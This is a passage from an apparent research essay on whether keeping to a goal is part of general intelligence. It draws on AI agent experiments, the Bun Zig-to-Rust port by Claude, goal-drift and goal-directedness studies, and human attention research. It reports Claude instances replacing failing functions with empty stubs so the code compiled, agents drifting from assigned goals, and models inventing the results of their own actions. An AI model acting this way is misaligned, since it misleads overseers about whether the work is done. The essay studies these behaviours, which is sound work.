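Adding a supervisor isn't always enough to keep an agent on its task. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a trial at the Wall Street Journal's offices in December 2025, in which one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 and another acted as its chief executive. The agents still ruined the business after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These real shops also rely on people for some of the work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines whose agents decide what to stock and what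 to charge, while the company's staff restock them for a fee. The staff can see whether a machine is empty, which the agents in the simulation often got wrong.

### Three minutes without writing

Like notes, a model's written reasoning is a kind of external memory, because the model can read back an intermediate result instead of working it out again. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how models perform when they have to answer without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Without it, across 43 sets of test questions, GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes.

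Agents that write and use tools have time horizons of many hours. METR puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which is 240 times the 3-minute horizon measured without written reasoning. This ratio is only rough because the two figures come from different models and different kinds of task. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019, while the horizon for agents has recently doubled every few months. Much of the progress on long tasks therefore seems to come from models using their writing and tools better.

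It is probably too strict to count only the goal coherence a model can maintain without writing anything down. By that standard, no current model would have more than a few minutes of it. The model writes its own reasoning, and we don't call people less intelligent because they do long division on paper. But if written reasoning counts as the agent's own, it is hard to say why a notes file or a list of unfinished jobs that the agent wrote for itself shouldn't count too.

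### Eleven days on Bun

A large software project in May 2026 used nearly all of these aids. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust catches many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun for years before the program can run. The original had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it. He and Claude finished in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner isn't neutral, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in a copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and this suggests that the new version is in everyday use.

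Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other instances of Claude recorded how long the program needs each piece of stored data. Sumner then tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. The work ran as about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances active at once. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

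When the translation was complete, none of it worked. The compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which became a list of jobs for the 64 instances. After that, the jobs came from Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Because the suite is written in a third language, it could test the old and new versions in the same way. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all platforms, with none deleted or skipped.

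The instances also made mistakes that no single one of them could easily have noticed. At first, they kept undoing one another's unfinished work, so Sumner had Claude ban the commands responsible. Later, when they had to get the code to compile, they began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

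The finished port still contained 19 known faults, since corrected. In one, Claude had set the limit on stored file names to a temporary value and left a comment that a later phase should replace it, but no later phase did. The limit fell from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded it. As with Sonnet's scratchpad, nothing ensured that the note was acted on.

The port involved fewer dependent steps than its eleven days suggest. Much of it resembled METR's thousand separate mathematics problems, because 64 instances could translate different files at the same time. The old program also served as a detailed specification for the new one. Designing Bun for the first time would have required many more decisions that depended on earlier ones.

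### Where the coherence lay

The test suite kept the goal fixed, since the same checks applied on the last day as on the first. But a test suite is not intelligent. If it was the main thing keeping the project coherent, it is somewhat less appealing to claim that staying on a goal is part of general intelligence. A defender could answer that the suite only stored a goal that people had worked out over several years.

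The harness kept the lists of unfinished jobs and started a new instance for each job. A loop that runs until a list is empty takes only a few lines of ordinary code, so crediting the harness seems to have the same result as crediting the tests. But Claude wrote the workflows at Sumner's request, and an agent that sets up reminders it will need later has some of the foresight people use when they keep a calendar. Like the necessity claim, the constitutive claim survives if we count the model and harness as one system, but then testing the model alone can't refute it.

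During the 11-day port, each instance of Claude only had to stay on a limited job, such as translating one file or finding faults in one change. If Claude counts as generally intelligent without the harness, general intelligence requires only enough coherence for jobs of that size. Staying on a goal would still be part of general intelligence, but in a weaker sense, since even translating one file means keeping to a purpose through many steps. An older model might have failed in the same workflows, but Sumner doesn't report a comparison.

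Sumner chose the goal, divided up the work, read the output on most days and decided when to merge. If the coherence was his, the project easily fits the constitutive claim, because the only participant who held the goal for all 11 days was a generally intelligent human. The project would then be poor evidence that AI systems can hold a goal for that long. The empty functions are the best argument that the coherence was Sumner's. The instances were making steady progress by the measure they had, the number of compiler errors. Correcting them took only one change to the instructions, but someone had to remember that the aim was a working program and see that the change was necessary.

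## Whether more capable models hold their goals better

A more capable model might have kept the aim of the Bun port in mind without Sumner's help. If goal coherence is part of general intelligence, models should keep to their goals better as they improve in other ways. The prediction is loose because one part can stay the same while the whole improves, as when a person's general health improves but their eyesight doesn't. But if models regularly got worse at keeping goals as they became more capable, that would be evidence against the constitutive claim.

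Studies of this question use "coherence" to mean at least three things: staying on an assigned goal, which is goal coherence as defined earlier; giving the same answer on every attempt at the same question; and having stable aims of one's own. A system can have the first without the other two. For example, an agent running a shop might pursue profit all year in every run, but sell different drinks each time and have no preference between shopkeeping and anything else.

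### Rankings of intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher then at Google Brain, doubted that smarter systems are more coherent. He observed that people are very intelligent but constantly undermine their own aims. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent.

To test the theory, he recruited 14 acquaintances who had done research in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them drew up a list of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people then sorted the list by intelligence, and six others sorted it by coherence. He asked the second group how well a single fixed set of preferences explained each entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".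 He didn't tell the judges his hypothesis.

Among living creatures, institutions and models, those ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment and gives good reasons for caution. The judges mostly agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted coherence differently. Intelligent creatures may also look incoherent because we don't understand them. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we can explain less of what it does.

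A more basic problem is that he told the judges of intelligence to ignore how effectively each entity used its intelligence. Anyone who thinks staying on a goal is part of intelligence would object that this instruction excludes the part in dispute. The coherence question also favours anything with one simple goal. A company with a hundred products has many goals but may keep to each for decades.

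Sohl-Dickstein concedes that a less coherent system can still be more effective. He treats effectiveness as roughly a system's total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with an ability of 100 that applies only 30% of it has an effectiveness of 30, compared with 9 for a system with an ability of 10 that applies 90%. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, thinks it would be more useful to ask how much a system influences its environment, and finds the survey too weak to support the essay's conclusions.

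### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers spread around their own average. Under the usual squared measure of error,

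error = bias² + variance, and incoherence = variance / error.

Incoherence ranges from 0, where the model is wrong in the same way every time, to 1, where its errors are entirely scatter around the right answer.

Suppose three models each forecast four times how many cans the shop will sell tomorrow, and the right answer is 10.

| Model | Forecasts | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
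| A | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| B | 11, 13, 11, 13 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| C | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Model C is the most accurate, but it also has the highest possible incoherence. Its forecasts vary exactly as much as Model B's, and its incoherence is five times as high only because it has no bias.

The study covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They fixed software in SWE-bench and answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, as well as questions about their own attitudes, such as how they would feel about being disconnected. Hägele and colleagues picked one of the disconnection questions as an extreme case. On that question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time.

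The clearest result is that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions could produce this pattern if they need more thought and also lead to more scattered answers, so Hägele and colleagues compared the model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts, which the question's difficulty can't explain. This still doesn't prove that thinking longer causes the scatter, because a model may both think longer and answer less predictably whenever an attempt starts badly.

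The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), they made fewer errors on all questions, which fits with larger models being more accurate at each step. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent, or less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose slightly, and the trend was noisy. Length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

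In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models grew from 47,000 parameters to 5 million, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that models learn what to aim at sooner than they learn to reach it reliably.

Averaging several answers reduced variance, as expected from statistics. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. This is hard to do in a shop, where an agent can't place the same order 32 times and average the results.

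### Objections to the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues suggested that failures of future AI might look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical forum post, argues that this conclusion depends on using "incoherent" in two senses. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent's actions serve no consistent purpose. Under Hägele and colleagues' definition, a model that is almost never wrong can be highly incoherent if its few errors follow no pattern, and a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

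The paper's formula for software repair makes this objection stronger. Each unit test, a small automatic check of the code, counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the code passes a test in a fraction *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence on a single test is the variance divided by the error, which equals *p*, the pass rate. A model that passes 99% of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.99, and a model that never passes has an incoherence of 0.

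This makes it hard to learn anything about goals by comparing large and small models. But it helps to answer one commenter, who thought the finding about length was trivially true because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. More failures on a single test would lower the measured incoherence. On longer tasks, error and incoherence both rose, so the failures increasingly fell on tests that the model sometimes passed.

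The post also objects to the paper's emphasis on cases in which larger models were less coherent. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The post dismisses the experiment with the bowl-shaped surface on the grounds that the small models missed the lowest point through lack of skill rather than by aiming for a different point. Another commenter pointed out that variation is sometimes the best policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a perfect player chooses at random.

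The paper also had a defender, who argued that a very capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, since it would be able to achieve that goal. He therefore considered scattered failures to be extremely weak evidence against having such a system.

In a reply written on their behalf, Hägele and colleagues conceded several of these points. They said that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for advanced AI. The paper now uses "error-incoherence". In the current version of their blog post, they describe the relationship between incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent and call the result on length their most robust finding. The paper's abstract still mentions that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings".

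Consistency across attempts is a poor measure of goal coherence. If an agent drifted from profit to friendly e-mails in every run of the shop, its incoherence score would be close to 0 because it failed the same way each time. An agent that made money with lemonade in one run and cola in the next would vary a great deal without ever losing its goal. The finding about length matters mainly for the diagnostic claim. If the results of long tasks depend more on chance than those of short ones, a single run of the shop is weak evidence of what a model can do, and a fair comparison needs many runs.

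### Drift under competing pressures

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested goal coherence more directly. They had a model manage investments for a fictional company and gave it one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of its holdings. Every simulated quarter, the model received new prices and bought or sold shares. It also received news of rivals doing well by pursuing profit, and e-mails from dissatisfied stakeholders. None of these messages told it directly to change its goal. In other runs, profit was the goal and low emissions the competing aim.

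The drift score compares this run with an undisturbed one. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable shares when undisturbed and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. Each condition had 20 runs. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

When the prompt only stated the goal of making a profit, the more capable models drifted more. Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9 after 30 quarters, and the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. With emissions as the goal, all four scored between 0.25 and 0.37. When Arike and colleagues added that this was the agent's "one and only goal", drift fell sharply in every case, and the more capable models showed the larger relative improvement.

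An investment manager whose stakeholders keep writing about emissions might reasonably conclude that the company's wishes have changed, so this result is hard to read as a simple failure of persistence. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or avoiding harm, values that developers train into models. A capable model may just be better at inferring what its correspondents want, and a firmer instruction specifies how much weight to give their wishes.

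That excuse applies less to a second test, in which the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. Here the more capable model held its goal better. Sonnet went back to its original goal after as many as 64 quarters of pursuing profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, though in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell the old shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without e-mails pressing it to do so. At the end of the runs with both a temporary goal and outside pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini named a wrong goal in a large majority of runs and Sonnet in none, so GPT-4o mini seems to have lost the goal itself and not just the habit of acting on it.

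To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying their earlier behaviour, much as models in the running-sum experiments repeated their earlier mistakes, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. When the models swapped histories, GPT-4o mini drifted less after continuing from Sonnet's record, and Sonnet began to buy some of the wrong shares after continuing from GPT-4o mini's.

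The second test supports the constitutive claim a little, since the model that returned to its goal most reliably was also generally among the strongest. But four models is a very small sample, and the first test points the other way. Arike and colleagues advise against using their simulation to compare newer models because it was already too easy for Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a follow-up, argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals. The best agents of 2026 work steadily through a simulated year in the shop, whereas every model in the original experiments of early 2025 had runs that broke down. Capability and goal coherence seem to have risen together, but developers have been training models for both, so the two would correlate even if they were separate abilities.

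### Ability that models leave unused

An agent may fail because it can't do the work or because it doesn't try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

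Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model would reach 17 cm if it fully used its measuring skill. If it reaches 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if it fully uses the skill it has.

It is hard to know what a model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated this by testing each model on the parts of a task separately, then simulating how well it would do if it applied all those skills. In one tower task, the model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. They first asked each model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances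 and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not make full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even after generating a note that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap between its performance and its abilities.

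The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. Goal-directedness had little to do with skill. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was its only task, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement. This is evidence against the idea that ability automatically brings goal coherence. It also matters for the diagnostic claim, because a model may do poorly on a long task by leaving ability unused, or do well through unusual effort.

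However, tasks such as stacking five blocks are much shorter than a year in the shop. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to finish promptly and keep their outputs short. If so, a model that skips measurements is following another goal. They could not test reasoning models systematically because those models often invented the results of their own actions, so the findings may not apply to the agents of 2026.

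*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies the same problem by examining the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It uses probes, simple programs that estimate an agent's beliefs and plans from that activity. Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent failed because its map was wrong or because it wandered off a route it knew.

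### Aims of one's own

None of these experiments tests whether a system has stable aims that it brings to every task. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn doubts that capable AI will have such aims, and bases the argument on how people live. People become more capable by earning money, taking courses and making friends with the powerful, whereas they become more coherent by going on long walks and thinking about what they have really wanted over the years. These activities compete for time, so someone who tries to resolve every inner conflict may accomplish little else.

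One objection is that this sets the standard too high. Coherence may only mean not undermining one's own goals, and most effective people manage that most of the time, even when they want many different things. Another reader replied that an incoherent superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would not be very useful, and so wouldn't really count as superintelligent. On this view, goal coherence is almost part of the definition. The reader allowed that a superintelligence might only answer questions, but thought people would soon turn it into an agent.

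The reply is convincing about assigned goals. A system that changed its mind every five minutes couldn't build a factory, and Soares's argument about obstacles implies the same. But the reply doesn't show that the system needs aims of its own. A surgeon who can't decide whether to stay in medicine can still complete a ten-hour operation. Another participant in the discussion made the same point, that coherence is a requirement of tasks rather than of minds, and 1a3orn largely agreed. The reply also defines superintelligence by its usefulness. That makes the constitutive claim true of superintelligence by definition, but leaves open whether it is true of human-level general intelligence.

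People disagree about whether current models have lasting aims. 1a3orn observes that models complete the instructions they receive but don't look for more tasks, as they might if they valued completing tasks for its own sake. Another participant disagreed, citing experiments in which models' choices seemed to depend on what would happen after the current task. If those experiments hold up, they are evidence about models' own aims, not about whether models can pursue someone else's goal for a year.

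## How people finish long projects with short attention

People can pursue a goal for a year, and some do for decades, but nobody thinks about it the whole time. A shopkeeper can keep a shop open all year while spending much of each day serving customers, answering the phone and thinking about dinner. Humans are the clearest example of general intelligence we have, so if goal coherence required unbroken attention, it couldn't be part of general intelligence.

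### Watching a clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. According to *Workload Transition*, these men were well trained and motivated, but they missed more and more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, observers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps.

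Mackworth found that observers reliably got worse at detection after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories in which detection rates began at roughly 67% to 85% and fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes also helped a great deal.

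Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Observers might become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, or they might see as well as before but want to be surer before reporting one. In 1963, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity, while Broadbent and Gregory found greater caution, though their observers didn't show the usual drop in detections. Other researchers suggested that people stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two. Few long projects resemble these experiments, which measure attention to a display on which almost nothing happens.

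### Wandering minds and changing screens

Attention also strays during ordinary life. For *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind* (2010), Killingsworth and Gilbert sent prompts to the phones of 2,250 adults at random moments of the day and asked, among other questions, "Are you thinking about something other than what you're currently doing?" People answered yes in 46.9% of the samples overall, and in at least 30% of the samples for every activity except making love.

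The figure depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018) asked one group of undergraduates a yes-or-no question over a week and got a rate of 40%, close to the earlier result. They gave another group five possible answers, from complete focus on the current activity to complete focus on something else. The rate in this group was 60% if anything short of complete focus on the current activity counts as mind wandering, but 12% if only complete focus on something else counts. The time between prompts matters too. In *How few and far between?*, Seli, Carriere and colleagues (2013) found that people doing a laboratory task reported more mind wandering when the prompts came further apart.

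None of these questions measures whether people lose their goals. If a shopkeeper plans next week's order in the shower, that counts as mind wandering, even though the planning probably helps the shop.

Gloria Mark, who studies how people work with computers, measures how long they look at one screen before switching. In an interview with Capuano for the University of California, she said the average fell from about two and a half minutes in 2003 to 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in recent years. Two other researchers found averages of 50 and 44 seconds, which seems to support the recent figure.

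The size of the fall is less certain. The early figure comes from a 2004 paper by González and Mark, *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness*. A researcher sat behind 14 employees of one investment company and timed everything they did. They spent an average of 2 minutes 11 seconds at a time on any device or document, and 2 minutes 52 seconds on computers. In *Neurotics Can’t Focus*, Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) tracked 40 workers' online activity for two working weeks and found a median of 40 seconds. Computer tracking can catch quick window changes that an observer misses or treats as a single activity, so some of the fall may come from the change of method.

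People can also switch screens without changing goals, as a programmer might when looking back and forth between the code and the manual all morning. González and Mark therefore grouped the employees' actions into projects, such as adding a feature to a program or training new staff. People worked on about ten projects a day and stayed with one for 11 minutes 28 seconds on average before switching. That is five times as long as they stayed with one device, but still very short for work that takes months.

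### Coming back to the work

In *No Task Left Behind?*, Mark, Gonzalez and Harris (2005) extended the observations to 24 people and more than 700 hours, and looked at what happens after people stop. Interruptions ended 57% of the stretches of work on a project, and people interrupted themselves about as often as others interrupted them. But people returned to 77% of the interrupted work on the same day. On average, they were away for 25 minutes 26 seconds and worked on two other projects in the meantime. In 90% of these returns, the observer saw nobody prompt them.

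Mark's 2008 slides, *The Challenges of Multitasking*, give a slightly different average of 23 minutes 15 seconds. People often quote this figure as the time it takes to concentrate again after an interruption, but the 2005 study measured how long people spent away from the work before they went back to it.

Finishing a long project depends heavily on returning to it after interruptions, as a rough calculation shows. If a book takes 1,000 hours to write, in stretches of 11 minutes 28 seconds, the writer must return to it about 5,200 times. If each interruption had a 0.1% chance of ending the project for good, she would have about a 0.5% chance of finishing. If that risk were 0.01%, her chance of finishing would be about 59%. Doubling her attention span would halve the number of returns, but cutting the risk at each interruption tenfold would help her much more. A writer who fails to return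 one day can still return the next, so the project ends only if she loses the goal permanently.

### How a suspended goal comes back

Psychologists used to picture goals as a stack of plates. Finishing the goal on top uncovers the one below, so a person always knows what to do next. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that no such stack exists. In their model, goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete, and the most active one directs what a person does. A goal's activation is

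m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since it was formed. Activation rises quickly while someone rehearses a goal, because n grows fast, and then falls as T increases.

Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second. Suppose a shopkeeper spends two seconds rehearsing her goal of finishing a cola order, so she brings it to mind about 20 times (n = 20). A minute after she began, the phone rings, and she spends two seconds taking in a new goal, dealing with a complaint.

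| Moment | Activation of the order | Activation of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| After rehearsing the order | 2.65 | – |
| After rehearsing the complaint | 0.93 | 2.65 |
| Five minutes later | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The order's activation stays below the complaint's, although the gap shrinks. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the order might sometimes come to mind first, but she can't rely on that. More rehearsal at the start would help, but it would take time, and a goal she has rehearsed too strongly keeps intruding after she has finished with it. Altmann and Trafton therefore think fading is useful, because it makes people check from time to time whether they are still doing the right thing.

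A cue reliably brings an old goal back because it is connected with the goal and gives it extra activation. If the shopkeeper sees the half-completed order form when she puts down the phone, and this adds 1 to the order's activation, the total rises to 1.05, easily more than that of any competing goal. But she must have noticed the form while she had the order in mind, or the two won't be connected. The form also won't help much if it reminds her of ten different orders.

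Altmann and Trafton tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs and often have to set one move aside to make others first. Later experiments support parts of the model. Trafton (2003) gave some people eight seconds' warning of an interruption. They prepared more and resumed their task faster than people who had no warning, though the group without warning improved with practice. With a similar puzzle, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to recover a goal the longer they had left it, as the equation implies. People also took longer after a more complex interruption, which the passage of time alone can't explain.

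These experiments last minutes, and the equation wasn't designed for projects that last years. Taken literally, it implies that a year-old goal would need about 80,000 retrievals, or more than 200 a day, to match the complaint at its peak. People don't do this, so something else must bring their long-term goals back to mind.

### Sticky notes, calendars and colleagues

People rely largely on objects to keep track of long projects. One of the employees in González and Mark's 2004 study kept up to seven sticky notes on the shelf of his monitor, each with the state of a project, such as whose reply he was waiting for. Others kept piles of printed e-mails or copied unfinished jobs from one day of a planner to the next. One named a mail folder "Z Immediate Attention Issues" so that it would always appear at the end of the list. The company also had a commercial program for managing tasks, but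 these employees didn't use it to keep track of their projects, probably because other windows covered it. As the model predicts, a reminder is of little use if nobody sees it at the right moment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes in the simulated shop were of little use for the same reason, since it didn't read them.

A calendar can remind people of a task on a chosen date, even if they have forgotten that there is anything to remember. A deadline does the same and also gives them a reason to act. *Managing Currents of Work* (González and Mark, 2005) found that 36 workers at two companies constantly renewed their overview of each project, much as a new instance of a model has to read the notes before it can continue. The workers also spent about 45 minutes a day organising their work, for example by sorting e-mail or finding out what they had missed.

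Colleagues mostly serve as a backup. In the 2005 study, they prompted only 10% of same-day returns, and those returns came after about an hour, compared with 21 minutes when people went back by themselves. People had also usually spent less time on the work that others reminded them of. The observers couldn't see every influence, though, and counted a return as self-started even if a sticky note had prompted it.

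This supports the view that long projects depend on reliably returning to the goal rather than on unbroken attention. Mackworth's observers even did better when something broke their attention. But people also need to remember where they left off. One employee said he sometimes repeated a test because he had forgotten which one he was running. Some work also needs longer uninterrupted stretches, and people in the study saved tasks that required concentration for the end of the day, when they expected fewer interruptions. Formal observation of each employee lasted only about three days, so the study can't show which projects succeeded or whether longer stretches would have improved them.

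### Plans that settle a question

When people return to an unfinished project, they mostly don't ask again whether it is worth doing. The philosopher Michael Bratman explains why in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). In his view, an intention is more than a strong desire because it settles whether to act. If a shopkeeper decides in January to open a second shop in June, she stops weighing whether to open it and starts working out how.

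Her plan is partial, since she hasn't chosen a site. It gives her new questions to settle, such as where to look and how to pay the rent, and it rules out some options, such as spending the same savings on a van. She also doesn't reconsider it easily. She would think again if the rent doubled, but not because she woke up in a bad mood. Bratman judges people's habits of reconsidering plans by how well those habits serve them over time, so it can be reasonable to stick to a plan even when rethinking it would have turned out better.

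Bratman thinks people need plans because they have limited time and attention for deliberation and because they have to coordinate with other people and with their own later actions. Without a plan, the writer of the 1,000-hour book might decide whether to continue each time she returned to it. If each decision took ten minutes, she would spend about 870 hours deciding.

This creates a problem for the constitutive claim. If people need stable plans because thinking is slow, a mind that could think through everything instantly might not need them. It could choose the best next step afresh every second. The answering system described earlier would work this way if someone connected its answers to actions. Stable plans would then be indispensable to people but not part of what general intelligence is.

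The best reply is that this mind would still need a goal, even if it could do without a plan. To open the shop in June, it would have to aim at that result in every new calculation and take account of the lease it signed in March. It would then have goal coherence without ever committing to a plan. Bratman's account therefore counts against the idea that *stable plans* are part of intelligence, which is narrower than the claim that goal coherence is part of it.

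The reply weakens the constitutive claim in another way, however. To stay coherent, the unlimited mind needs only good reasoning at each moment and a constant goal, which could come from whoever keeps asking the questions. Persistence then looks more like a result of good reasoning with a constant goal than a separate ingredient of intelligence. The necessity claim is easier to defend, at least in practice, because any mind that anyone could build has limited time and computing power. Such a mind probably needs some way to avoid reopening every question, whether or not that is part of what makes it intelligent.

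### People and agents with more time

In 2024, METR compared people and AI agents under different time limits on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, such as making code run faster. More than 60 human experts took part, usually for eight hours at a time. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

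The figure of 32 hours is a total across separate attempts, so it doesn't show that people get better at staying on a goal as time grows. Four experts who work for eight hours each reach that total, and none of them has to stay on the problem for longer than a working day. The improvement from two hours to eight is better evidence of what one person does with more time, though some of it reflects a slow start. The scores measured improvement over a solution that METR supplied, so an expert who was still reading the code after two hours had gained nothing yet.

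Those agents are now old. METR later included the RE-Bench problems in its time-horizon tests and put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so experts probably no longer overtake the best agents at eight hours on this kind of work. We can't work out the new crossover point from a time horizon, because it doesn't compare people and agents given equal amounts of time. Newer agents can do a lot with more time. They ported Bun in 11 days instead of an estimated year, although Sumner kept track of the overall goal for them.

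### What evolution selected for

People's difficulty with long projects may be weak evidence that machines will struggle with them too. Ngo argues that coherence must be hard to achieve because people still struggle with it after strong evolutionary selection, but this argument fails if the selection was weak. It may have been, because much of our ancestors' work might have required little planning beyond the next day.

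Foragers had to decide months in advance where to live and hunt, and they had to raise children for years. Many other animals face similar demands. But a task can last for years without requiring anyone to keep the goal in mind. Parents return to a hungry child many times a day without a plan, because the child cries and they are attached to it. The first cold night reminds people to move to the winter camp. A doctoral thesis has no comparable built-in reminder. Evolution could have made people very good at long tasks that come with such reminders without making them good at pursuing any project they choose.

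Some preparation is harder to explain this way. People who dry meat in summer for the winter have to act well before they are hungry, though they may know from custom when to start. A defender of the argument from weak selection can add that people may have been capable of abstract planning for only about 50,000 years, or some 2,000 generations. That isn't decisive, since the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread in less than 10,000 years. But that ability is a much simpler trait than the ability to carry out a complicated plan.

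Even if selection was strong, we could infer little about machines from it, because it acted on brains that can't store a long text exactly or copy what they know into another brain. Agents have different limits. An agent can store every e-mail word for word and never search for the one it needs, while a shopkeeper who has forgotten what that e-mail said may still remember that it exists.

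## Whether intelligence and goal-keeping come apart in people

If keeping to a goal is part of general intelligence, people who reason well should usually be better at it than others, and brain damage that ruins one ability should harm the other. Reasoning and goal-keeping do go together in laboratory tasks that last seconds, but there are striking exceptions in tasks that last an hour or a year.

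### A rule that slips the mind

People with damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain, sometimes ignore instructions that they can repeat perfectly. Duncan and Baddeley, in *The central executive component of working memory*, mention a patient who was given scissors and string and asked not to cut yet. He started cutting at once. When someone pointed this out, he agreed that he wasn't supposed to cut the string but kept cutting. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, named this goal neglect and showed that it also happens to healthy people.

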